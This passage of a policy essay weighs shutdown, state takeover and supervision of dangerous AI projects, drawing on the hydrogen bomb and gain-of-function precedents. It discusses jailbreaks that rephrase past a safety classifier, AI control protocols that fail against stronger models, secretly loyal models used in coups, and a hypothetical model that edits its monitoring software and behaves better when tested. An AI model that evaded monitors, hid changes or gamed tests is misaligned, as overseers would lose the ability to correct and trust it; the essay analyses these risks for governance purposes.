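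Whistleblowers would probably not have been enough. A 1998 law lets intelligence employees and contractors take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general and then to the congressional intelligence committees, but the transfer was apparently lawful, so whistleblowers may have had nothing to report.

For an AI program, the list would need to include every copy of the weights, the staff and the chips. Copies are easy to hide, but a renamed project needs as much electricity as before, so the auditor should also check the computing bills. Judges or legislators with clearances could receive the detailed findings. The public could at least get a yearly statement of whether any part of a cancelled program was still running under another name.

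Dropped safeguards are hard to notice. A project that stops paying for privacy research keeps its other contractors and costs slightly less. An auditor would have to know which safeguards the original program had and ask about each one.

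## Military use and capabilities that both attack and defend

A model that finds software flaws can be used for both attack and defense, so the June 2026 order also took Mythos 5 away from defenders, including some of the US government's own security testers.

### What defenders lost in June

A week after Lutnick's letter, the National Security Agency (NSA) told some analysts that they would lose access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The NSA spies on foreign communications and protects classified American networks. Its red teams, which attack those networks with permission to find weak points before adversaries do, reportedly lost the model too, because they had been using it through Project Glasswing. Defense One relies on anonymous sources, one of whom said the agency might still be able to use earlier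 versions.

Senator Mark Warner said that, according to the NSA's director, Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours." A US official later said Warner had misunderstood a description of red-team tests. The model had found some flaws within hours but could not necessarily exploit them that quickly, according to an Associated Press report relayed in iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US gov systems*. Even if the official is right, the NSA was learning about flaws in classified networks before an enemy did, and the red teams then lost access to the model.

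More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the order. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), they wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". But SC Media reported that they also called these models "quite good" and "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. These claims are in tension, because if other models do nearly as well, the order took little away from either defenders or attackers.

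The signatories could reply that attackers can switch to a substitute more easily than defenders can. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* notes that the best Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does. A criminal can use one immediately, while a bank's lawyers may forbid its engineers to send the bank's code to a Chinese service.

The cut was also uneven. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reports that the security company Dragos and the network manufacturer Cisco kept the older Mythos Preview. The European Union spent weeks negotiating access for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which lost it days after Anthropic offered it. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. At the G7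 summit in France that week, diplomats discussed a scheme with Lutnick to give "trusted partners" access for cyber defence. Michael West Media's *G7 debate trusted partners access to cutting-edge US AI* reports that the partners could have been countries or companies.

American officials have some reason to hesitate over such requests, because every additional organisation gives spies another place to steal a password, and the United States can't inspect a foreign agency's security as easily as its own. But allies mostly run the same software as Americans. If a German engineer reports a flaw in a common operating system, the manufacturer fixes it for everyone. When the controls ended, Anthropic could resume its plan to bring in 150 more organisations from over 15 countries. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again,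 so a foreign hospital or power company still can't safely build its defences around the model.

### When defence gains more than attack

Suppose a program has five serious flaws, and an attacker needs only one that the defender hasn't repaired. An older model finds each flaw 30 percent of the time and a newer one finds it 90 percent of the time. If the two sides search independently, the attacker's chance of getting in depends on who has the newer model and how fast the defender makes repairs:

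| Who has the newer model | Defender repairs everything it finds | Defender repairs half of it in time |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 69% | 77% |
| Defender only | 14% | 59% |
| Both | 38% | 97% |
| Attacker only | 99% | Over 99% |

Giving the model to everyone is safer than giving it to nobody if repairs are fast, but more dangerous if they are slow. Giving it only to the defender is best in both columns, which is the reasoning behind Project Glasswing. A government order that takes the model from trusted defenders while attackers keep something similar moves the situation towards the bottom row.

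The numbers are invented, and assuming that the two sides search independently understates the defender's chances. Two people running the same model will often find the same flaws, so the defender's repairs would remove many of the attacker's options. But a real attacker can also study a repair to learn what it fixed, then look for computers whose owners haven't installed it.

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, two AI governance researchers, argued more generally in 2019 that when both sides invest more in finding flaws, attackers gain at first because defenders still miss so many, but defenders gain later, once they can find nearly all of them. A model that is moderately good at finding flaws may therefore be worse for security than an excellent one, so it is risky to judge a model by its skill alone.

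Repair speed may matter more than the skill of attackers or defenders. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts by exploiting a Windows flaw. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it. A browser that updates itself is in the left column of the table, while an old hospital scanner may be worse off than anything in the right column. The German Marshall Fund says average repair times fell by roughly 47 percent in 2025 as AI scanning spread. That would favour defence, though the figure predates Mythos and an average can hide slow repairs to equipment such as old hospital scanners.

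It also matters how much of an attack the model can do. Josh Kamdjou, who runs the email-security company Sublime Security, told Bloomberg Government that there is a "huge delta" between understanding a flaw and using it in an operation. A defender who learns of a flaw can start repairing it, but an attacker still has to write an exploit, avoid detection and find the data or machine they want. A model that only finds flaws therefore helps defenders more. Defenders have less of an advantage with a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, which got through AISI's whole simulated network by itself.

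Biology is less favourable to defenders than software is. A software company can send a fix to a billion devices overnight, whereas a vaccine takes months to develop and longer to distribute. A government with good reason to keep a hacking model available to defenders may have much less reason to do the same for a model that designs viruses.

### The state as regulator, customer and weapons developer

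A government deciding whether to halt a model may also be using it. In April 2026 the NSA was using Mythos even though the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, had blacklisted Anthropic. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the military was using more of Anthropic's tools while arguing in court that they threatened national security. In June the Commerce Department issued the export order. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) noted that the department considered Anthropic's models too dangerous for foreigners, while another arm of the government considered the company too dangerous for its own use.

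These positions are less contradictory than they sound, but each agency has its own interest in the answer.

The NSA has an interest in leaving some software flaws unrepaired. It reportedly uses Mythos for offensive cyber operations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, which relays the Financial Times. About half a dozen Anthropic engineers reportedly work at the agency to adapt the model. Nobody has said publicly whether the engineers take part in active operations. If the model finds a flaw in software that China and American hospitals both use, the NSA can report it and protect the hospitals, or stay silent and use it against China. Since 2017 the United States has had a published procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several agencies weigh this choice.

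The WannaCry attack shows how keeping a software flaw secret can cause harm. The NSA had reportedly used the Windows flaw behind the attack for more than five years. It told Microsoft only after somebody had stolen its tools, and North Korean hackers then built WannaCry around one of them. If a model finds thousands of flaws, officials must decide far more often whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret.

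As a customer, the state wants a product with few restrictions. On 5 June the White House told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A developer might set such a limit because it thinks the model is unreliable for some task, but under this directive it loses the contract even if it is right.

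The same people can hold several of these roles. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, is also responsible on the Super Intelligence Force for the government's relationship with the labs and for how they report incidents. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports his claim that Anthropic was under export controls within two hours of refusing to withdraw the jailbroken model. Michael presented this as proof that the administration acts urgently in a real emergency, and a regulator does need some way to deal with a company that refuses. But a developer negotiating contract terms with the Pentagon now knows that the Pentagon's negotiator also has a say in what happens after an incident.

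None of this proves that the June order had a military motive. The order also cut off the NSA's access, which would be odd if officials had wanted to keep the model for their own weapons. It looks more like poor coordination. Coordination also seems to have been poor in April, when the NSA had Mythos but CISA, the civilian agency that helps protect American infrastructure, did not. Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the administration had spent a year reducing CISA's capacity, though it is unclear whether that explains why the agency lacked access.

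Congress has dealt with a conflict like this before. The Atomic Energy Commission made nuclear weapons, promoted nuclear power and regulated the safety of reactors. Critics complained that it was too lenient with an industry it was trying to build, and in 1974 Congress moved safety regulation to a separate agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

### Military exemptions

Under Article 2, the EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by armies or private contractors. According to the preamble, this is because national security is the responsibility of each member state and international law is a better framework for regulating weapons. The preamble adds that the Act does apply once someone uses the same system for a civilian purpose, such as policing.

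A developer that sells a general-purpose model to the public has to follow the Act, even if it also sells the model to an army. But if the army keeps an adapted copy purely for defence, that copy falls outside the Act. The European Commission could make the developer withdraw the model from the market, but the army could probably keep using its copy.

The main American policy on autonomous weapons, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, was revised in January 2023 and does not ban them. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and most weapons that select and attack targets without further human input need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. The Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, the post Michael holds, is one of the three who must approve development. Systems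 that defend a base or ship under human supervision are exempt from this review, and the department's deputy head can waive it for urgent military need.

The directive, which is the rule most people have in mind when they discuss military AI, also excludes autonomous cyber capabilities. An NSA operation that used Mythos to break into a foreign network would therefore not need the directive's senior review, though other laws on intelligence and armed conflict would still apply.

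It is reasonable to review military uses secretly and faster, because a public report on a weapon's weaknesses would help the enemy and an army can't wait ten working days during an attack. But the exemptions go further than these reasons justify by removing some uses from review entirely. A halt with the same exemptions would end the uses that outsiders can see and leave the others running. Classified work can continue even after a public order to close it.

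### The hydrogen bomb decision

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, sooner than most American officials had expected. The physicist Edward Teller and others wanted the United States to respond with a crash program to build the "Super", or hydrogen bomb. A hydrogen bomb uses the explosion of an atomic bomb, which splits heavy atoms, to fuse light ones. Its designers saw no clear upper limit to its power.

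The Atomic Energy Commission consulted its scientific advisers, whose chairman was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory. The eight who met at the end of October unanimously opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. They thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years, but nobody yet had a design that worked. The bomb would also need tritium, which reactors could make only by producing less plutonium for ordinary atomic bombs. The advisers thought the existing atomic arsenal was enough to respond to a Soviet attack, even one with hydrogen bombs.

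Their moral objection was that such a large bomb would mainly kill civilians. Six of the eight wrote that it might become "a weapon of genocide" and that nobody should ever produce it. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "an evil thing considered in any light". Fermi and Rabi wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge against developing it, and argued that existing instruments could detect a test even without inspectors. All eight recommended building more atomic bombs, including smaller ones for the battlefield.

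The government kept this debate secret, although a senator let slip on television in November that work on a superbomb was under way. The commissioners sided with the advisers by three votes to two. Harry Truman then sought advice from a committee made up of Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, who had opposed the bomb. They met Truman for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950. By one later account, he asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, was told that they could, and said that in that case there was no choice.

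Truman announced the decision the same day, so the public debate began only after he had made it. Twelve physicists called for a pledge never to use the bomb first. When Hans Bethe, one of the twelve, wrote a critical article for *Scientific American*, the commission made the magazine destroy 3,000 printed copies because it considered some technical details secret. In 1954 the commission withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance after proceedings in which his opposition to the bomb was one of the charges. This probably discouraged other advisers from recommending restraint.

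The advisers were right to doubt the design they had seen. But in early 1951 Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a different one, and the United States tested it in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a weaker thermonuclear weapon in August 1953 and a full two-stage bomb in November 1955.

Historians disagree about whether restraint could have worked. Herbert York, a weapons physicist who later wrote a history of the decision, argued that the United States could have waited until after the 1953 Soviet test to start and still had its own bomb at about the same time as the Soviet one of 1955. McGeorge Bundy, a national security adviser to John F. Kennedy, criticised Truman's government for never seriously exploring an agreement with Moscow. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet program, doubts that Stalin would have held back too, because Soviet scientists were already working on the bomb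 before Truman's decision. Andrei Sakharov, one of those scientists, wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or as stupidity.

Holloway and Sakharov make a strong case against expecting a Soviet halt, but York's argument doesn't depend on one. He claimed that the United States could safely wait and see, because it had a large arsenal and would notice a Soviet test. Truman asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb. He also needed to ask how much the United States would lose by starting later, but the meeting lasted only seven minutes, which left little time for that question.

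That second question also applies to AI, as does the danger of letting a few people who share the same secrets settle it. A single idea about training could also make a forecast obsolete, as happened suddenly with the bomb in 1951. However, the bomb had no civilian users and no defensive use comparable to repairing software, and the government was developing it, so the government could stop the work by not funding it. Fermi and Rabi's proposal applies least well to AI, because a large hydrogen bomb test leaves debris in the atmosphere that other countries can detect, whereas a training run can finish without anyone outside the building knowing what it produced.

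### Pauses in virology research

Virologists have tried stopping dual-use research more than once. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread from person to person. The researchers wanted to know which mutations would let it spread easily between people, so that health officials could watch for them in birds. Critics feared that there would be an accident or that someone would use the papers as instructions.

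In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause, which ended up lasting a year. They stopped experiments likely to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals and stopped work with strains already altered in this way, but continued to study viruses found in nature. During the pause, an American advisory board that had wanted to withhold details of both studies dropped its objection to revised versions, and journals published them in full. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before his was published. The pause gave governments time to write rules, but it did nothing to keep the method secret, and the scientists whose work was in dispute had set its terms.

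In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and flu samples at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for "gain-of-function" experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It asked researchers with existing grants to pause such work voluntarily. An agency head could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. The pause initially affected 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health later let ten of them continue.

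The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department began reviewing risky projects before funding them. Scientists who needed the experiments to develop animal models or vaccines had complained that the pause was too broad. Others thought the new review was too weak and too secretive. The department didn't name the reviewers, and the public learned from *Science* in 2019 that it had approved two bird flu projects. Neither the pause nor the review covered privately funded research.

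On 5 May 2025 Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and other countries that lacked adequate oversight. He also ordered them to suspend such research in the United States until the White House had a new policy, which it was to write within 120 days. Agencies could make exceptions but had to report them. The definition covered research on any infectious agent or toxin if the work could have significant consequences for society. Researchers complained that they couldn't tell what this included, and that summer the National Institutes of Health suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis. The White House missed the September deadline for the new policy.

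Some of this would work for AI. The flu researchers stopped one kind of experiment and kept monitoring natural viruses, and a government could likewise stop a model from writing exploits while letting approved defenders look for flaws. A small group can also quickly agree to stop, and there are fewer frontier developers than there were signatories in 2012. But those signatories weren't giving up billions of dollars in revenue. Withholding federal grants would hardly affect companies that raise their money from investors, so a government would have to regulate them directly.

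Dangerous work is harder to identify in advance in AI than in virology. A virologist who selects for airborne spread knows what the experiment may produce, while a company that trains a model to write better software may unintentionally make it better at hacking. However, a developer can withdraw a hosted model more easily than a journal can withdraw a published method. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) makes a similar comparison with the encryption controls of the 1990s, which failed once strong encryption was freely available. It adds that states, which have the data centres to run a stolen model, are among those most likely to steal its weights.

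## Shut down, continue under state control, or continue under supervision

The flu researchers could stop or carry on under new rules. A government that thinks an AI project is dangerous can also take it over. In a shutdown, the company stops training and everyone stops using the model, with no date for starting again. Under state control, the work continues but officials direct it. Under supervision, the company runs the project on conditions set by a regulator, which can order a halt if the company breaks them. A suspension for repairs counts as supervision, because everyone expects the model to come back.

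### How the three responses compare

These are rough judgements for one project in a country that has several:

| Test | Shutdown | State control | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | Prevents any that this model would cause | Little change at first | Fewer, if tests can detect the fault |
| Misuse | Ends it on the company's servers | Less by the public, perhaps more by the state | Less, if the safeguards work |
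| Theft of the weights | Less likely if someone guards or deletes every copy | Harder, but more tempting | Harder, if inspectors enforce security rules |
| Racing | One competitor fewer | Less at home, perhaps more with China | Less, if the rules bind every company |
| Concentration of power | Slightly more, among the remaining companies | Much more | About the same |
| Reversal | Easy for some weeks, then harder; impossible after deletion | Possible in law, but the officials in charge may resist | Easy |
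| Benefits lost | All of them | Most public uses, if the state keeps the model for itself | Some uses, and some time |

A takeover does little to reduce the risk of accidents at first because the same engineers are still running the same model. Officials could slow the work down, which a company with competitors might not dare to do, but they could also speed it up.

If a government shuts down one of four leading AI companies, most of that company's customers and researchers will move to the other three. If the closed company was the most careful of the four, the industry becomes less careful on average.

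Supervision depends on more conditions than any other option in the table. It works only if regulators discover a fault in time and are willing to act on it.

### The argument that nobody can build superintelligence safely

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, argue for shutdown in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument about superintelligence has four steps:

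1. Engineers grow a model instead of designing it. They adjust billions of numbers until it performs well, and they can't read its goals from those numbers.
2. Many different goals would produce the same good behaviour in training, so the model will probably end up with goals its developers didn't want. Evolution gave people a taste for sweetness because sugar contains energy, and people then invented sweeteners with no calories.
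3. A superintelligence with such goals would want resources that people are using and would expect people to interfere. It would be better than they are at planning, hacking and engineering, so it would win.
4. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but nobody would survive this one.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that all such projects everywhere must stop under a treaty. By their reasoning, closing a single company would achieve very little.

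The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to an earlier version of this argument in 2022. He agreed that developers may get only one attempt with a system powerful enough to take over, but argued that they can learn beforehand by studying weaker systems, which will fail in similar ways. Events in 2026 partly support him. Weaker models misbehaved, and outside researchers worked out why. But OpenAI's agents were getting online in May, and they still attacked Hugging Face in July.

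The philosopher William MacAskill, reviewing the book, objected to the comparison with evolution because developers can watch a model in many situations, correct it and train it again, which evolution could not do deliberately. He also pointed out that a model's slightly wrong goals need not include killing anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a small mismatch in goals becomes a large one when a very capable system pursues those goals as far as it can.

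Redwood Research has developed a more practical reply, a set of methods it calls AI control. Developers assume that the model may be hostile and set up checks that should hold anyway, such as having a weaker but trusted model review its work. A company could then use a model it doesn't trust, even for safety research. This presumably fails once the model is much cleverer than whatever is checking it.

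Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) makes a broader case against moratoriums by comparing AI to electricity. In electricity's early days, a cartoonist drew a dead lineman tangled in wires, but luckily nobody banned it. However, electricity killed people a few at a time, so engineers could learn from each accident. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that superintelligence would give engineers that chance, so the comparison assumes what they dispute.

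The argument seems right that nobody has yet demonstrated a reliable way to control a superintelligence. Its claim that extinction is nearly certain is harder to accept, because every step has to hold. If each of the four steps has an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones do, the chance that all four hold is about 41 percent. That would still be an overwhelming reason not to train a superintelligence, but it is a much weaker reason to withdraw a model like Fable 5, which people had already used without losing control of the world. A government that accepted the argument would stop large training runs first.

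### The case for state control

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in "The Project," chapter IV of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that the US government would have some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 or 2028. He thought outright nationalization was possible but expected a smoother process, in which the leading labs would agree, more or less voluntarily, to merge their efforts. The merged project would work with the Pentagon much as Boeing does, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

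His main reason is that a private company probably can't keep its weights from Chinese spies who have made stealing them their top priority. Stopping them would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring of staff and physical protection for data centres, and he thinks this need alone is nearly enough to justify state control. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier lab already. If so, American labs need much better security, but a takeover wouldn't undo past thefts. The state could also provide guards and vetting without taking over the company. And governments lose secrets too, as the NSA did with the hacking tool later used in the WannaCry attack.

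Aschenbrenner also expects superintelligence to be the most powerful weapon in existence, and he doesn't want a chief executive to command it any more than he would want Elon Musk to command the nuclear arsenal. He argues that competing companies can't slow down without falling behind, whereas a single project could use part of its lead to solve safety problems. He admits that he isn't confident the government would be competent at this, but he expects startups to be worse.

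His forecast has partly come true. He expected a frightening demonstration, such as AI hacking critical systems by itself, to push the US government into action. In 2026 AI agents did hack a real company, though not a critical one, and the government has become much more involved. The labs haven't merged, but his forecast has another year or two to run.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called in November 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It wanted Congress to fund long-term contracts with AI and cloud companies, and it wanted the Pentagon to give their supplies its highest priority rating. Despite the name, the proposal would leave these companies in private hands and pay them to go faster. That might help if the danger is that China builds AGI first, but it would make things worse if the danger is a faulty model.

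Ackerman wants nationalization because he distrusts the owners. In his October column he argues that outsiders can't tell whether the companies are building an extinction machine or exaggerating to attract investors. This is his best point, because either would be a good reason to let outsiders inspect the companies, but he goes much further. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, calls the takeover a question of sovereignty, says the owners should get nothing for their companies, and proposes using the Defense Production Act. That Act no longer allows the president to requisition property, and the Constitution requires compensation. Ackerman also objects that the industry is embedding itself in the security state, but a seizure under a defense law would give the models to the president who runs that state.

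Ackerman also attacks a draft bill that Anthropic supports. The bill would let regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. He describes this as permission to kill up to 50 people. That is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a release doesn't make smaller harms legal. But he has reason to be uneasy when a company helps draft the threshold for its own products.

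Others on the left disagree about what public ownership would change. Senator Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, fears that a handful of billionaires will decide the future with almost no democratic input. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), which opposes his plan, describes it as giving the government voting shares, board seats and the power to block decisions that would harm the public. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) replies that AI exists to cheapen labour and concentrate power, whoever owns it. Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, complain that both companies promised to resist commercial pressure and then gave in to it. But a government that owned half of an AI company would also feel some commercial pressure, because it would lose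 its half of the profits if it voted to block a dangerous release.

The R Street Institute's Adam Thierer rejects all state ownership, from full nationalization to small stakes. He argues that officials would have to choose which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop, choices now settled through competition and trial and error. The R Street Institute adds that some of today's leading AI firms were unknown a few years ago, that heavy review procedures protect established companies, and that political control encourages cronyism. This is a good argument against running a whole industry from Washington, and it explains why the lost benefits could grow every year. It applies less to a single company whose model has gone wrong. Under Thierer's preferred alternatives, broad taxes and general regulation, someone in the government would still have to decide what happens to that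 model.

### One project or several

Aschenbrenner's plan would replace several competing projects with one. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine whether that would be an improvement.

American companies would no longer race each other, although teams inside the project still might. But regulation could also slow several companies, and competition has benefits because rivals examine each other's products and want to look responsible. In June, other companies reported the Fable 5 jailbreak.

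The effect on the race with China is uncertain. If the United States put all its AI chips into one project, it might gain a bigger lead and so have more time to stop and fix problems. But China might respond by merging its own projects. A large official project might also be slow and bureaucratic, and politicians who had created it to beat China would find it hard to pause at the crucial moment.

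A single project starts with an advantage against theft because it gives spies fewer targets. If four companies each have an independent 10 percent chance of losing their weights in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 34 percent. A single project with a 20 percent risk would be safer than the four together, even though its risk is twice that of any one company. But the project would attract more spies than any of the four, and if it grew large it would have more staff who could leak. Forethought concludes that centralization would probably keep the weights from weaker thieves but not necessarily from China, which has the most resources and would want them even more.

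The main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. It would have no Western competitor with the expertise to expose its mistakes, less reason to sell its best models to the public, and closer ties to the government. Legislators could write safeguards into its charter, for example by letting many companies sell services based on its models. But those safeguards would be policies, which the people in charge could later abandon more easily than they could get rid of competing companies.

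Hadshar and Davidson think it's very unclear whether centralizing AI development in one project would be good overall. They tentatively guess that it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. No experiment has tested this, but they're right that the case for one project depends on safeguards that nobody has designed in convincing detail.

### How a takeover could make a coup easier

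*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, explains how a small group could use advanced AI to seize a country. Their reasoning applies to a state takeover like this:

1. The government takes over the leading project and closes or absorbs its competitors. A few officials now decide who may use the strongest models.
2. AI systems gradually replace the researchers, then analysts and civil servants, and eventually some soldiers. Those systems follow whoever controls them.
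3. A leader gives an illegal order. In the past, thousands of people had to cooperate, and any of them could refuse, resign or tell a journalist. The AI systems carry out the order unless someone has trained them to refuse.
4. Courts, legislators and journalists find out late. No other organisation has models good enough to discover the plot or resist it.

Step 3 matters most because refusals have stopped coups. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

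The plotters might not need to control the project openly. An insider could train a model to be secretly loyal to one person while behaving normally in every test. If that model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

Aschenbrenner replies that private control carries the same risk. He thinks a chief executive with superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the US government, and that an unvetted employee might misuse a model without anyone noticing. Davidson and his co-authors also count company executives among the possible plotters. Aschenbrenner trusts the constitutional system more because courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained the government for centuries, but he says the special governance structures of AI labs collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He presumably means November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman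 and reinstated him within days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

That example also shows how much power the staff had. A company that automated their work would lose this check, as would an army that automated the work of its soldiers. Aschenbrenner's trust in generals has the same problem, because it depends on people who can refuse orders, and advanced AI could make those people unnecessary.

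The risk exists under both kinds of control, but it is probably greater after a takeover, because the people who control the model then also command the police and the army. A company with a dangerous model has neither, and the government can still arrest its managers. This advantage of private control would disappear if one company got so far ahead that the government could no longer restrain it.

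Developers can train models to refuse to help with a coup, and outside inspectors can look for hidden loyalties. Reason similarly calls on AI developers to build respect for civil liberties into their models, since a government may not follow its own rules. A coup is illegal, so a model that refuses only to take part in one would meet even the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses". The Pentagon and its suppliers would still need to agree on what the model should count as illegal, preferably before anyone gives an illegal order.

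### Supervision and "soft nationalization"

A government can gain a lot of control over an AI company without taking it over. In 2024 Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke predicted, without endorsing it, that the US government would do this gradually, adopting one policy after another as its security concerns grew. They called the process "soft nationalization" and expected full nationalization only as a last resort, because a combination of weaker measures would nearly always give the government what it wanted.

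The forecast has held up well. Since the start of 2026 the government has excluded one developer from defense contracts, taken two models off the market, and had another company limit its first customers to an approved list. So far, it hasn't needed to own any of the companies. Officials have also discussed taking stakes in AI companies, an idea Fortune (2026) dismissed as a disguised bailout because most of the companies were losing so much money.

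Soft nationalization can include supervision, but much of what has happened since the forecast isn't supervision in any useful sense. A supervised company needs to know the conditions it must meet, and it can't plan around conditions that depend on which official interprets them. In Persuasion's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, Ball, who drafted the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, says that the Pentagon had expanded Anthropic's contract with basically the same limits on use only a few months before it objected to them. The government was free to change its mind about the contract and could have ended it.

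Congress may soon set rules for blocking or shutting down AI systems. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), a partisan page that relays Reuters reporting, describes talks between senators of both parties on a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in court. A separate House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would allow the Homeland Security secretary to slow, suspend or shut down AI products. Sacks, who defended the June order, predicts that Democrats will use a review system to suppress opinions they call disinformation. A power to block releases could be abused that way, but that order gave officials a similar power with fewer limits. His worry is therefore a reason for precise criteria and a right of appeal.

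An October opinion piece in Common Dreams proposes a fuller version of supervision. Before a frontier developer could sell shares to the public, it would need a federal licence, which would require independent testing, insurance and a power to pause training that no contract could override. According to the piece, Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade and can't cancel about 80 percent of that, so it would still owe roughly $414 billion if a regulator ordered a long pause. A company in that position has a strong reason to argue that its model is safe, and so do its shareholders. A supervisor would therefore need the power to order a pause even if the company couldn't easily afford one.

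### A project with an unreliable safeguard

Suppose a company sells a model that writes excellent exploits, and its classifier stops 98 percent of attempts to misuse it. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 different phrasings has about an 87 percent chance of getting at least one past the classifier. Nobody has stolen the weights, and a competitor will have an equally capable model in five months.

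A shutdown would prevent misuse of this model, but the benefit would shrink once the competitor released its own. Defenders would lose a useful tool in the meantime. The company would also have no reason to finish a better classifier, so the competitor's model might have the same weakness.

A takeover wouldn't improve the classifier either. It would let officials close public access, but they could do that with an order and not risk losing the engineers who know how to repair the safeguard.

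Supervision fits this project best. The regulator could limit the model to approved organisations while the company trained a new classifier and government testers attacked it. If the new classifier misses only one attempt in 1,000 and the company suspends any account after ten attempts, an attacker with one account has about a 1 percent chance of success. With 100 accounts, the chance rises to 63 percent. The regulator should therefore keep the model restricted until the repairs work and the company is checking who opens accounts.

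The answer would change if someone had stolen the weights. The thief could remove the safeguards, so a better classifier on the company's servers would not affect the stolen copy. Taking the model away from defenders would only make the theft more damaging.

### A project with a model that evades its developers

Suppose a company uses an unreleased model to write code for its next model. Staff discover that the unreleased model has been changing the software that monitors it and hiding the changes. It also behaves better when it recognises that it is being tested. The company retrains it, reports that the problem is gone and wants to continue with more monitoring.

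Supervision is much weaker here because it relies on tests and records that the model may be able to manipulate. Say officials think there is a 50 percent chance that the retrained model still evades its developers. Their test normally catches 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 10 percent. But if dangerous models can recognise the test and hide, so that it catches only 20 percent of them, a pass lowers the chance only to 47 percent.

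State control would put the same model under people who understand it less well. The model could become more dangerous if they connected it to military or intelligence networks. The government could still help without running the project, by guarding a copy of the weights on machines with no outside connection.

The company should stop using this model, including for internal work, and stop training its successor, because the model may have tampered with the code. Switching the model off removes most of the danger, because the danger comes from this model running inside this company, provided that no copy or program it left behind is still running. In the first project, much of the danger would return with a competitor's model. The company should keep at least one copy of the model so that researchers can find out what went wrong.

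Yudkowsky and Soares would want the project to stay closed. Christiano's reply gives a reason to study the model first, since the staff caught it while they could still switch it off. Before anyone restarts the work, outside researchers should be able to explain the behaviour, predict when it will occur and show that a repair removes it in situations the model hasn't seen. A few more clean tests wouldn't be enough. Other companies probably train their models in similar ways, so the regulator should warn them and check whether their models do the same.

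## Who should decide, and by what procedure

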